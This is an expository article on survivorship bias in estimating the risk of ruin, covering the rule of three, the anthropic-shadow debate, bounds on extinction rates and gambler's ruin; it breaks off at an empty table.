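# Survivorship bias in estimates of catastrophic risk learned from experience

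## How a record kept only by survivors understates ruin

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that came through some selection. In a well-known case from the Second World War, statisticians at Columbia University examined the damage on American bombers that had returned from missions. The holes showed where a bomber could be hit and still fly home. One of the statisticians, Abraham Wald, therefore proposed armour for the parts where the returning aircraft had no damage, because he inferred that bombers hit there had not come back.

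Wald could reason this way because he was not subject to the selection himself and knew how many bombers had taken off. An agent that learns only from its own history has neither advantage. An agent here is anything that acts, observes the result and adjusts what it does next, such as a driver, an investment firm, a robot or a program that learns by trial and error. Its history cannot contain any event that would have ended it.

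The simplest way to estimate a risk from experience is to divide the number of times the event occurred by the number of steps, n, that the agent has taken, such as rides, trades or flights. The result is called the *naive frequency* because it makes no allowance for how the record came to exist. It works well enough for most events. A courier who has had 12 punctures in 1,000 rides can expect one about every 83 rides, and the estimate becomes more reliable with each further ride.

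*Ruin* is an outcome after which the agent gathers no more experience. Probability theorists call it an absorbing state, since a process that enters it never leaves. The *hazard*, written p, is the true chance of ruin in one step. An agent can count only the events it survives, so any agent still counting has recorded zero ruins, whether p is one in a million or one in ten.

Whether an event counts as ruin depends on who is keeping the record. A crash that destroys a delivery drone is ruin for the drone, but a company with four hundred others survives to record it. Unlike any single drone, the company can also add up the *exposure*, the total number of steps that all the drones took, including the ones that later crashed.

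Liaw and Plaut (2025) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all of the theory of sequential decision-making assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error and so can try everything. Some theorists limit the loss that one action can cause. Others restart the environment after every episode or assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other. Without such an assumption, the learner must identify catastrophic actions without taking them, which is impossible in the worst case. For example, given two unfamiliar actions, one with unlimited gain and one with unlimited loss, it can only guess which is which.

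### A thousand agents

Suppose that 1,000 agents each set out to take 1,000 steps, and each step carries an independent probability p = 0.001 of ruin. The chance that an agent survives all n = 1,000 steps is (1 − p)^n = 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so about 368 agents finish and about 632 are ruined. Each survivor's record shows 1,000 steps and no ruin, which gives a naive frequency of zero. Pooling the survivors' records gives the same estimate, because the combined 368,000 steps also contain no ruin.

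If the agents face an equally rare loss that they survive instead of ruin, such as a broken part they can replace, all thousand complete their steps. About 368 record no loss, 368 record one, 184 record two, and 80 record three or more. Most of their estimates are poor, since the 368 with no losses put the rate at zero and the 264 with two or more put it at double the true value or higher. The average over all thousand agents is still 0.001 because the high estimates offset the zeros.

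| After 1,000 steps at a chance of 0.001 per step | Loss that the agent survives | Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that still hold a record | 1,000 | about 368 |
| Agents whose record shows no event | about 368 | about 368 |
| Average naive frequency across the records | 0.001 | 0 |

A record with no events is equally probable whether the event is fatal or non-fatal. The average differs because of the other 632 agents, whose records raise it to the true value when the event is non-fatal but are missing when it is fatal.

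The two cases differ more as the record gets longer. After 5,000 steps with non-fatal losses, more than 99% of the agents would have had at least one loss, and most would have an estimate fairly close to 0.001. With ruin, about seven agents would remain, each with a naive frequency of zero and five times as much apparent evidence of safety as before.

### Three causes of an empty tail

A record may contain no events from the tail of a distribution, its rare and extreme end, because it is short. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that when an event has a small probability p at each step, an agent that takes c/p steps has a chance of about e^(−c) of never meeting it. That chance is 37% after 1/p steps, 13.5% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p.

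Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tested 50 versions of a program that keeps a simulated human body standing, saved at even intervals over its training, on randomly chosen starting poses. By the end of this test 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the researchers had no basis for choosing among those 36. To get a reference figure, they then ran each version for 160,000 episodes, and only two never fell. Survivorship had not filtered these records, because a simulated fall does not stop the tester from running the next episode, and every fall was counted. The first test was too short for failures this rare. In the median case the body fell once in about 110,000 episodes, and a 95% chance of seeing even one fall would have taken over 300,000, more than the training itself had used.

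More testing can make up for a small sample but not for selection, which removes records because the event occurred in them. Even when failures are logged, the calculation can introduce selection. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found this in contrastive reinforcement learning, a method for training simulated robots to reach goals. The method learns from past runs where an action tends to lead. From a given moment in a run, it draws a later position at random, giving the position h steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), where γ is just below 1, so nearer positions count for more. Over an endless future, these weights add up to 1. If the robot falls after L steps, the positions it reached have a total weight of only 1 − γ^L, which Li and colleagues call the survival mass.

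The established method discards the missing share and scales the rest back up to 1. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments. At that value, a run that ends in a fall after 10 steps has a survival mass of just under 0.10, so rescaling gives its positions about ten times too much weight. A run of 500 steps has a survival mass above 0.99 and hardly changes. They prove that the resulting estimates of an action's value are never below the true ones, and the inflation is worst for the runs that failed soonest. The robot can therefore learn to rush at a goal and fall over on arrival. Li and colleagues note that one could in principle keep the missing share by treating failure as an absorbing outcome with its own probability, but they chose to multiply the survival mass back in, partly because it makes little sense to give a robot failure as a goal.

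The third cause is that learners stop collecting evidence about a hazardous action when they avoid it. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent either acts or abstains in each round, and abstaining gives it no information about what acting would have led to.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studies programs that take a camera image and a planned path and generate a video of what would happen next. Developers train these world models on driving logs that contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare, they are too dangerous to stage in large numbers, and the drivers who collect the data defuse most conflicts in time. So even when a log does include a dangerous moment, it nearly always ends well.

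The Wisconsin team took 100 scenes from dashcam footage that ended in a real collision. They gave each model the image from half a second before impact, along with the path the car actually took. Of two existing models, Vista produced a collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In the other videos, the car typically strayed from the path it had been given, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing; sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model, trained on videos of accidents as well as routine driving, produced a collision in 86 scenes. It also produced a collision in 8% of the clips from the same collection where none had occurred.

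The size of that gap warrants some caution, because the new model had trained on other videos from the same accident collection and its training gave extra weight to surrounding road users. "Survivorship" is also a slightly loose label, since a test car that crashes can still leave a recording. Much of what the logs lack is probably missing because it rarely happens or is avoided.

### The zero-failure bound

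An empty record still says something about the hazard, because a high hazard would have made the record improbable. The *zero-failure bound* is the highest hazard still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n steps and no failure. The chance of no failure in n independent steps is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For n = 1,000, the exact value is 0.00299, or about 0.003.

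Medical statisticians know this result as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule also gives the amount of testing needed to show that something is safe. Uesato and colleagues estimate that showing a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles would take at least 100 million miles of test driving. At 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 300 million miles without a crash.

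In the thousand-agent example, each survivor calculates an upper bound of 0.003 on the hazard, three times the true value. This bound means only that an agent would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving this long if the hazard had been any higher.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, which can be far above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, although the old agent caused such a reaction in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior (a probability distribution for the risk, fixed before the data come in) that centres on the old agent's rate, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the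 count is zero. Even among priors that statisticians use to express ignorance, the 95% limit here ranges from nearly zero to 1.8%.

The bound is not always the cautious choice either, because a deliberately high figure for a test's false-positive rate makes illness look less probable after a positive result. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came to 1.8% with the rule-of-three figure for the false-positive rate, and to 5.3% with their own best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

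The 95% confidence level applies to the method as used by everyone who starts, and it need not hold among those who finish. After 5,000 steps at a hazard of 0.001, each of the seven remaining agents computes a bound of 3/5,000 = 0.0006, which is below the true hazard. The guarantee still holds, because those seven are well under 5% of the 1,000 who started. When the bound is too low, it is too low for every survivor, and philosophers disagree about whether a lone survivor should correct for this. The derivation also assumes that the steps are independent and the hazard is constant, so a bound from 1,000 steps in calm conditions does not apply to rough ones.

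### Three proposed corrections

The bound shrinks only as fast as an agent accumulates steps, and those steps don't recover the missing events. Three kinds of remedy aim to supply them. The first is a reset, which returns the agent or its environment to a starting state after failure so that learning can continue. It would have to undo the damage completely while leaving the agent a memory of what went wrong. The second is simulation, which lets an agent experience ruin without real harm. It would have to reproduce fatal outcomes by the right mechanism and at the right frequency, and knowledge of both would have to come from somewhere other than the survivors' records. The third is pooled data, which combines the histories of many agents. The pool would have to include the agents that ruin removed and the number of steps each had taken, and someone the event could not reach would have to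 keep it. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), written for engineers whose AI agents run mobile networks, recommends simulated failures during planning and complete logs of successes and failures, which are a form of pooled data.

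## Whether a lone survivor should correct its estimate

After 5,000 steps at a hazard of 0.001, about seven of the thousand agents remained, and all of them underestimated the hazard. Someone who knows that the others were ruined can correct for this. A survivor with only its own record cannot, but it may know that its record would contain no ruin whatever the hazard was, and it could raise its estimate for that reason. Risk researchers and philosophers have debated whether a lone survivor should do so, mainly in the case of humanity. Geologists, for example, could not find traces of an eruption or asteroid impact that ended all life on Earth, because they would not exist if one had happened.

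Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that humanity should correct its risk estimates for the fact that it has survived. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. Researchers usually estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by how often such events have happened. Ćirković and colleagues hold that this method systematically underestimates the risk of events that destroy observers, and that historical estimates deserve no confidence when an event would certainly extinguish humanity.

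### The overconfidence factor

In each step of their model (a generation or a century, for example), a dangerous event such as a supervolcanic eruption happens with probability P, and life survives it with probability q. The probability of no event in a step is therefore 1 − P, the probability of an event that life survives is Pq, and the probability of extinction is P(1 − q).

A world that still has inhabitants has been through no fatal steps. The chance of getting through a single step is 1 − P + Pq, so in a long survivor's record the share of steps with an event is about

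Pq / (1 − P + Pq)

The true chance is P. Dividing P by this share gives the factor by which the naive frequency falls short:

(1 − P + Pq) / q

Ćirković and colleagues consider an example in which an eruption has probability P = 0.5 and life survives one with probability q = 0.1. Among 2,000 inhabited worlds, eruptions would strike 1,000 in one step and end life on 900. Of the 1,100 worlds still inhabited, 100 would have an eruption in their record, or 1 in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The record therefore understates the chance by a factor of 0.55/0.1 = 5.5, which is the fraction of worlds still inhabited divided by q.

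If life survives every event, q is 1 and the factor is 1. As q falls toward zero, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the denominator approaches zero, so the factor grows without limit. With P still at 0.5, it is 50.5 at q = 0.01 and 500.5 at q = 0.001. At q = 0 the record is always empty, so the estimate is zero and multiplying it by a finite factor can't give the true chance. When events are rare as well as deadly, the factor is close to 1/q.

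The arithmetic is correct for any world whose P is known. The dispute is over what the arithmetic implies for someone who lives in a world, does not know its P, and has to estimate it from the record.

### A coin, a dog and an observer on Mars

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas uses almost the same model, which he calls Supervolcano. One person, an Earthling, lives in each generation until life ends. Jack is the nth Earthling, for some large n. He knows q and wants to estimate P. The geological record shows eruptions in a fraction f of past generations, none of them fatal. Thomas thinks Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as he would if f were the fraction of heads in a long series of coin flips. He argues for this by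 starting with the coin and changing one feature at a time until he reaches Jack's situation.

Jacob flips a coin n times to find P, its chance of landing heads, and gets k heads. The probability of any particular sequence with k heads is P^k (1 − P)^(n−k), which is highest at P = k/n. The peak narrows as n grows. Unless Jacob began by ruling out some values, a long enough series will leave him confident that P is near k/n.

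Now suppose that Jacob's dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog barks with chance 1 − q, and so stays quiet with chance q. By the end it has not barked once. Heads stand for eruptions here, and a bark stands for a fatal one. The probability of the sequence together with the silence is

q^k × P^k (1 − P)^(n−k)

The extra factor, q^k, is the same for every value of P, so it does not affect which values the evidence favours. The silence would be evidence that there were few heads if Jacob had not already counted them.

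The next example is Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and finds the same record that Jack finds. Her data cannot suffer from survivorship bias, because she would still have been there to note an eruption that ended life on Earth. Thomas argues that she should reason as Jacob does. He takes seriously the complication that eruptions on Earth, unlike Jacob's coin, change how many people ever live.

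The last comparison is between Jill and Jack. They can both know the model, the value of q and the full history of both planets, including that the nth Earthling exists and is called Jack. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Given what they both know, each could only be Jack or Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why "I am Jack" should be more probable under one value of P than under another. So if Jill should believe that P is near f, Jack should too. Jill could have found a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but in the Bayesian view of evidence this matters only if it changes what their actual evidence supports.

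One might object that Jack knows without looking that no eruption was fatal, since he is alive. Thomas replies that Jack first has to learn that he is on Earth, because reflection alone could not tell him that he is Jack rather than Jill.

### Why a frequency of 1/11 does not imply a chance of 1/2

If P is 1/2 and q is 1/10, a survivor should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of past generations. Yet a survivor who finds eruptions in 1/11 of past generations should believe that P is about 1/11. Both statements are true, though they seem to conflict. The first is a prediction of the frequency from a known P, while the second is an inference about P from a known frequency. That inference depends on how many worlds with each value of P have lasted long enough to contain a survivor.

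Suppose that a million worlds have P = 1/2 and another million have P = 1/11, with q = 1/10 in all of them.

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Worlds that still have life after 11 generations | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Of those, worlds with exactly one eruption on record | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Among the surviving worlds with P = 1/2, the most common record is one eruption in eleven generations, which 39% of them have. Only 10% of the surviving worlds with P = 1/11 have that record, since most have no eruption. The record alone therefore favours P = 1/2 by about 4 to 1. But the surviving worlds with P = 1/11 are 280 times as numerous, so a person who finds that record is about 72 times as likely to live in a world with P = 1/11 as in one with P = 1/2.

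The cancellation is exact for any P, q and length of record. Write S for 1 − P + Pq, the chance of getting through one step. The chance of getting through n steps is S^n. Given survival, each step had an eruption with probability Pq/S and none with probability (1 − P)/S. The probability of surviving with a particular sequence of k eruptions is therefore

S^n × (Pq/S)^k × ((1 − P)/S)^(n−k) = q^k × P^k (1 − P)^(n−k)

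Every S drops out, leaving the formula for Jacob and the silent dog. A longer record makes the frequency stronger evidence for the higher value of P, but it also makes survival stronger evidence that P is low, and these two effects still cancel.

Thomas diagnoses the error as a form of base-rate neglect. If a medical test misses fewer than 1% of the people who have a disease, a negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who was almost certainly ill beforehand may still be more likely than not to be ill after testing negative. Likewise, Jack was already confident that P was very low before he looked at the frequency, because he knew that life had lasted for n generations. Seeing the frequency then raises his estimate to f. Thomas admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to decipher, so they may have meant only the first of the two statements.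 But they write in their abstract that the frequencies of observer-destroying catastrophes "are systematically underestimated", which reads as advice about how to treat a record.

### A thousand steps and no ruin

When every dangerous event is fatal, the record is empty and P equals the hazard, p. Thomas's answer stays the same. Anyone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should become confident that its chance of heads is close to zero, and after 1,000 quiet generations Jack should become confident that p is close to zero. The naive frequency of zero is probably an underestimate in both cases, because no chance can be lower than zero.

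Bayes's theorem turns this into a number. Suppose that an agent starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Its mean estimate is then 1/2. The probability of surviving n steps at hazard p is (1 − p)^n, and the theorem reweights each possible hazard by that probability. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the new mean is

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

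After 1,000 steps the mean hazard is 1/1,002. An agent that treats its survival as uninformative keeps its estimate at 1/2, so it would expect an even chance of ruin on step 1,001 and, if it survived that long, on step 1,000,001.

To see which agent is right, suppose a million agents each receive a hazard drawn at random from the uniform prior. The chance that an agent survives n steps is 1/(n + 1), so about 999 of the million survive 1,000 steps. On the next step, about one of the 999 is ruined. An estimate of 1/1,002 matches this result, while an estimate of 1/2 implies about 500 losses.

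The estimate can still be badly wrong for particular survivors. At a true hazard of 0.005, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.995^1000, so roughly 7 in 1,000 agents survive. Each of them estimates its hazard as 1/1,002, about a fifth of the true value. These agents have little effect on the average error because they are rare among survivors. Of the agents in the larger group that complete 1,000 steps, only about 0.7% have a hazard of 0.005 or more, while 63% have a hazard below 1/1,002 and so overestimate their risk slightly. A survivor cannot tell whether its own estimate is too high or too low. If every survivor multiplied its estimate by five to correct for the few whose hazard is much higher, the estimates would be less accurate on average.

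This defence is only as good as the prior. If every agent faces a hazard of 0.005, every survivor of 1,000 steps underestimates it, and none can detect the mistake from its own record. The information that hazards cluster around 0.005 has to come from outside that record, such as from knowledge of how the machine works. An agent with that information in its prior would rightly change its estimate very little after a lucky run.

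In the discussion under Rose's (2024) *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper to readers interested in existential risk, Will Howard tried to base an objection on the selection of survivors. In his example, a player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and a red ball means extinction. After an unknown number of rounds, the game master offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Jack plays for real from the start, while Jill's draws before the choice are only practice. Howard pointed out that Jack always reaches the choice having seen only green balls, so he will always draw again, even from a jar that is 20% red. Jill would have seen the red balls and taken the 10% chance.

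Howard later withdrew the objection, partly because he had written a program to simulate the game. More Jacks reach the choice when their jar has few red balls, and Bayes's theorem already accounts for this. If half the jars are 20% red and half are 1% red, after ten rounds 11% of the Jacks with 20% red jars remain, compared with 90% of those with 1% red jars. A remaining Jack faces a risk of about 3% on the next draw, well below the 10% on offer. Roughly one in ten of the remaining Jacks has a 20% red jar and makes the wrong choice.

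### Survivors that somebody went looking for

In some cases one should discount survival completely. Thomas describes David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This gives David almost no evidence about the diet, because he would presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy. The ten life histories could be identical in both cases, but only in the second could David's sample have included people who died before 100.

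Suppose a company launches 1,000 drones and an inspector asks to see one that has completed 1,000 flights. At a hazard of 0.001 per flight, about 368 drones qualify. At 0.005, only about seven do, but the chance that at least one qualifies is still 99.9%. The company can almost certainly show the inspector a qualifying drone either way, so seeing it tells the inspector almost nothing about the hazard. If the inspector had instead marked one drone before its first flight, its chance of completing 1,000 flights would be 37% at the lower hazard and 0.7% at the higher one. Its survival would favour the lower hazard by about 55 to 1.

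Another of Thomas's examples shows that the impossibility of contrary evidence doesn't by itself determine what someone can infer. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, so she can't catch smaller fish, and everything she catches is longer than six inches. Normally she could infer little or nothing about smaller fish from this. But if she knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is strong evidence that the pond has no small fish.

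On Thomas's account, a lone survivor that reads its own record resembles the marked drone, in that nobody searched the wreckage at the end to find it. In a preprint, *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues more generally that selection reasoning applies to any set of entities filtered by some process, whether or not they are observers. He thinks that presenting the problem as special to observers bypasses established methods in probability.

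However, the survivor's record is evidence about its own hazard and may be little evidence about anyone else's. Scott Alexander asked under Rose's post how Thomas's argument could fit with the fact that most planets cannot support life, although people find themselves on one that does. Trammell, another commenter, answered that a long record on Earth supports the view that Earth is a safe place for life, but that it would be a mistake to infer that other planets are safe too. Among the million agents with random hazards, those that complete 1,000 steps have a mean hazard of 1/1,002, but a new agent with a hazard drawn from the same prior still has an expected hazard of 1/2. The survivors' experience would help a newcomer only if both faced the same hazard, for example because they shared a design.

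### Bounds on the rate of extinction

Two well-known estimates of natural extinction risk allow for the anthropic shadow. One is *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), which estimates how often natural events destroy a planet or sterilise a region of space. Some physicists had worried that a particle collider might trigger such an event, and an official report had answered that natural collisions were far more likely to do so. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that nearly four billion years of life on Earth give a false sense of security, because that record doesn't seem to rule out even the possibility that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky.

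They therefore looked for evidence that could have turned out differently without preventing humans from existing. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and people could have detected another planet's collapse by its gravity without necessarily being harmed. No such check exists for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming or survive observing it.

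Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit the possible rate of vacuum decay. If sterilising events happen at random with an average interval τ, a region of space stays unharmed for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before an event reached them. The time observers take to evolve after their planet forms does not affect the calculation. The chance that an observer's planet formed as late as Earth is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that sterilising events happen at most about once per billion years.

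Thomas objects that Tegmark and Bostrom take the evolution of observers as given and consider only what Earth's late formation adds. But observers could not have evolved if vacuum decay had come first, so their existence is also evidence about τ. The full evidence is that no decay has reached this region in 13.7 billion years, which has probability e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. Setting that probability to 5% gives a lower limit on τ of about 4.5 billion years, which is the zero-failure bound again, 13.7 divided by 3. On Thomas's analysis, trying to avoid the anthropic shadow nearly doubled the highest rate compatible with the evidence. Both limits make the risk tiny on a human timescale, so the difference matters little in practice.

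Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the plausible extinction rate. At a constant rate μ per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Surviving 200,000 years would be about a million times less probable at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 than at a negligible risk, so they treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit. It would be ten times less probable at a risk of 1 in 87,000, and they consider the true risk likely to be lower. When they counted from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the limit of 1 in 87,000 fell to 1 in 870,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 at 95% confidence for the 200,000-year record.

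Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether selection could have distorted these figures. A species can study its own past only after it has developed something like language, writing or science, a stage they call observerhood. If observerhood takes a long time to reach, every species that reaches it will have a long record of survival. They calculated the probability of a 200,000-year record at each extinction rate, given that humanity survived long enough to reach observerhood.

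In the simplest model, a species has the same chance each year of becoming observers. Making that chance extremely small raised the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If extinction were frequent, the few species that became observers would have done so unusually early, so they would see only a short record of survival. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and with species normally taking a million years to become observers, a typical observer would look back on only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high rate.

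The distortion becomes severe if observerhood always takes a fixed time. If that time is 195,000 years, a species with a 200,000-year record has learned only from the last 5,000, and the record no longer rules out yearly risks above 1 in 10,000. Models that require many steps, or in which the chance of observerhood rises very steeply, approach the same result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find all of these implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the odds against surviving for 200,000 years would be hundreds of millions to one, and they see no reason to think that early observerhood is even less probable. They point out that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

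Thomas reaches the same limits without ruling out the fixed-time model. He argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conditioned on humanity surviving until observerhood and so discarded the evidence this survival gives about μ. People know that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and reached observerhood within that time. The probability of this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species which lasts that long reaches observerhood in time. The second term does not depend on μ, so the original calculation still holds, whichever model of observerhood is right. The need for a long gestation is a discovery about the world, and together with the existence of human scientists it implies that their ancestors survived for a long time.

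The disagreement also applies to machines. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that an observer need not be conscious, and that a machine would have to allow for selection if its ability to estimate a parameter were correlated with that parameter. A robot estimating its own chance of destruction is in that position. By Thomas's argument, it needs no separate correction if it counts its survival as evidence from its first step onwards rather than taking it for granted.

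Both sides accept that the limits cover only hazards that have stayed constant or declined. The limits do not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which early humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked their figures against evidence that does not depend on humans having survived. The highest estimate they cite for the median extinction rate among mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which fits within their limits. Asteroid craters provide another such check.

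### What depends on self-locating evidence

The complication that Thomas raised about Jill concerns *self-locating evidence*, which is information about who, where or when one is. Suppose that Jacob forgets who he is and considers two equally probable worlds, one with 10 people and one with 100. When he learns "I am Jacob", his odds on the smaller world should rise by a factor of 10, since any given person is one of 10 people there and one of 100 in the larger world. If an event affects how many people will live, Jacob may therefore give it different probabilities before and after he learns his name, and only one of them can equal the event's known chance.

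Thomas holds that one's confidence should match the known chance in normal situations, where people know who they are. Otherwise, every ordinary inference from a coin would depend on how the coin might affect the size of the population. He accepts whatever confidence this implies for the bizarre state of not knowing who or when one is. He expects this position to be one of the controversial points.

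His opponents would have to show that some other treatment of self-locating evidence brings the shadow back, and the two best-known treatments do not. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person gives extra weight to worlds with more observers, because those worlds offer more chances for any given person to exist.

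Jessica Taylor applied both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the Cold War in a post subtitled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She supposed that the chance of a cold war ending in extinction was either 99% or 10%, that both were equally likely, and that equal numbers of people live before the war and, if humanity survives, after it. The higher risk starts with a probability of 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA, because high risk tends to mean fewer people. For someone alive after the Cold War, both assumptions give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, which is the ratio of the two survival chances, 90% and 1%. Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow in a universe with a single inhabited world, but found that she had been applying it wrongly. The two assumptions can give different answers only when the worlds that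 remain possible have different numbers of people.

Such worlds are easy to construct, and SSA and SIA then still disagree somewhat. Trammell considered an observer in year two who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. If the world can last at most two years, SSA and SIA both reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. If a third year is possible, SIA still gives 36% but SSA gives 40%. Lukas Finnveden found a similar gap, 38.5% against 36%, with two planets and two periods. Trammell traced these gaps to the *doomsday argument*, the inference from SSA that one probably lives in a world with relatively few people, so that extinction is nearer than it seems. In every case, survival still lowers the estimate substantially.

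Trammell and Finnveden found that the full shadow returns if people reason as though they were drawn at random from only those observers who live at the same stage of history, in worlds that got that far. Survival to that stage is then certain, so it gives no information. Finnveden called this a wild choice of reference class, the group of observers among whom people count themselves as typical. Neither he nor Trammell thought that Ćirković and colleagues had argued for it. Toby Crisford, who had criticised the shadow in an earlier post, had also concluded that only a strange reference class that is difficult to define could rescue it.

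Another commenter, quila, argued that an agent can keep its 50/50 opinion about whether the risk is high and weight each course of action by its chance of being alive to carry it out. Acting as if the risk is low then does better, other things being equal, because an agent is more often alive to act in low-risk worlds. The weight is the same survival probability that Bayes's theorem would have used.

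No published reply to Thomas seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but the theory of self-locating evidence on which his conclusion rests is still unsettled. In the preprint *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) reject SIA because it favours crowded universes, and they reject using SSA without considering whether the reasoner exists at all. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly these memories exists by the probability of being that person among everyone in the reference class. In a world that lasts either one period or two, the chance that someone with a particular set of second-period memories exists is proportional to the chance of surviving the first. The probability of being that person is then the same at every hazard, whether the reference class includes both periods or only the second, so survival counts in full as evidence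 about the hazard. Brewer and colleagues claim more generally that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They support this with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for a later paper.

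## Repeated risk of ruin, and why one life differs from the average of many

The dispute over the anthropic shadow is about what a survivor should believe its hazard to be. An agent that already knows its hazard still has to decide how many times to accept it. Since it gets through n steps with probability (1 − p)^n, its chance of ruin over n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a constant hazard of 1% per step, the chance of ruin is 9.6% after 10 steps, 50% after 69 and 99% after 459. For any constant hazard above zero, this chance approaches certainty. An agent can avoid this only if its hazard keeps falling fast enough. If a hazard of 1% halves at every step, the hazards add up to 2%, and the agent has a 98% chance of never meeting ruin. If the hazard is 1% divided by the step number, the total grows without limit and ruin is still certain eventually, although its chance takes around 10^30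 steps to reach 50%.

### Gambler's ruin

In *gambler's ruin*, the hazard depends on how much the agent has left. A gambler starts with i coins and stakes one coin per round, winning a coin with probability w and losing it otherwise. Play stops when the gambler has N coins or none.

Let R_i be the chance of ruin for someone holding i coins. One round later that person holds either i + 1 or i − 1 coins, so

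R_i = w R_(i+1) + (1 − w) R_(i−1)

Rearranging gives R_i − R_(i+1) = r (R_(i−1) − R_i), where r = (1 − w)/w. Each further coin therefore lowers the chance of ruin by r times as much as the coin before it did. The chance is 1 with no coins and 0 with N, and adding up the differences between those two points gives

R_i = (r^i − r^N) / (1 − r^N)

or 1 − i/N when the game is fair and r is 1.

A gambler who bets one coin at a time and wants to turn 10 coins into 20 has a 50% chance of ruin if each bet is a fair coin toss. Betting on red at an American roulette wheel, where the chance w of winning each bet is 18/38, raises the chance of ruin to 74%. A gambler who plays on without a target is certain to be ruined in a fair game. If w is above 1/2, the chance of ruin without a target is r^i, where r is (1 − w)/w and i is the number of coins at the start. At w = 51%, that is 67% for a gambler who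 starts with 10 coins and 1.8% for one who starts with 100.

This gambler gets some warning, because a gambler can count the remaining coins and can't go broke on the next toss while holding three. An agent that faces the same hazard at every step, like the thousand agents in the earlier example, gets no such warning.

The game also illustrates selection in a case small enough to write out in full. Suppose the gambler starts with a single coin and makes at most three fair tosses, winning on heads.

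| Sequence | Coins after each toss | Tosses made | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
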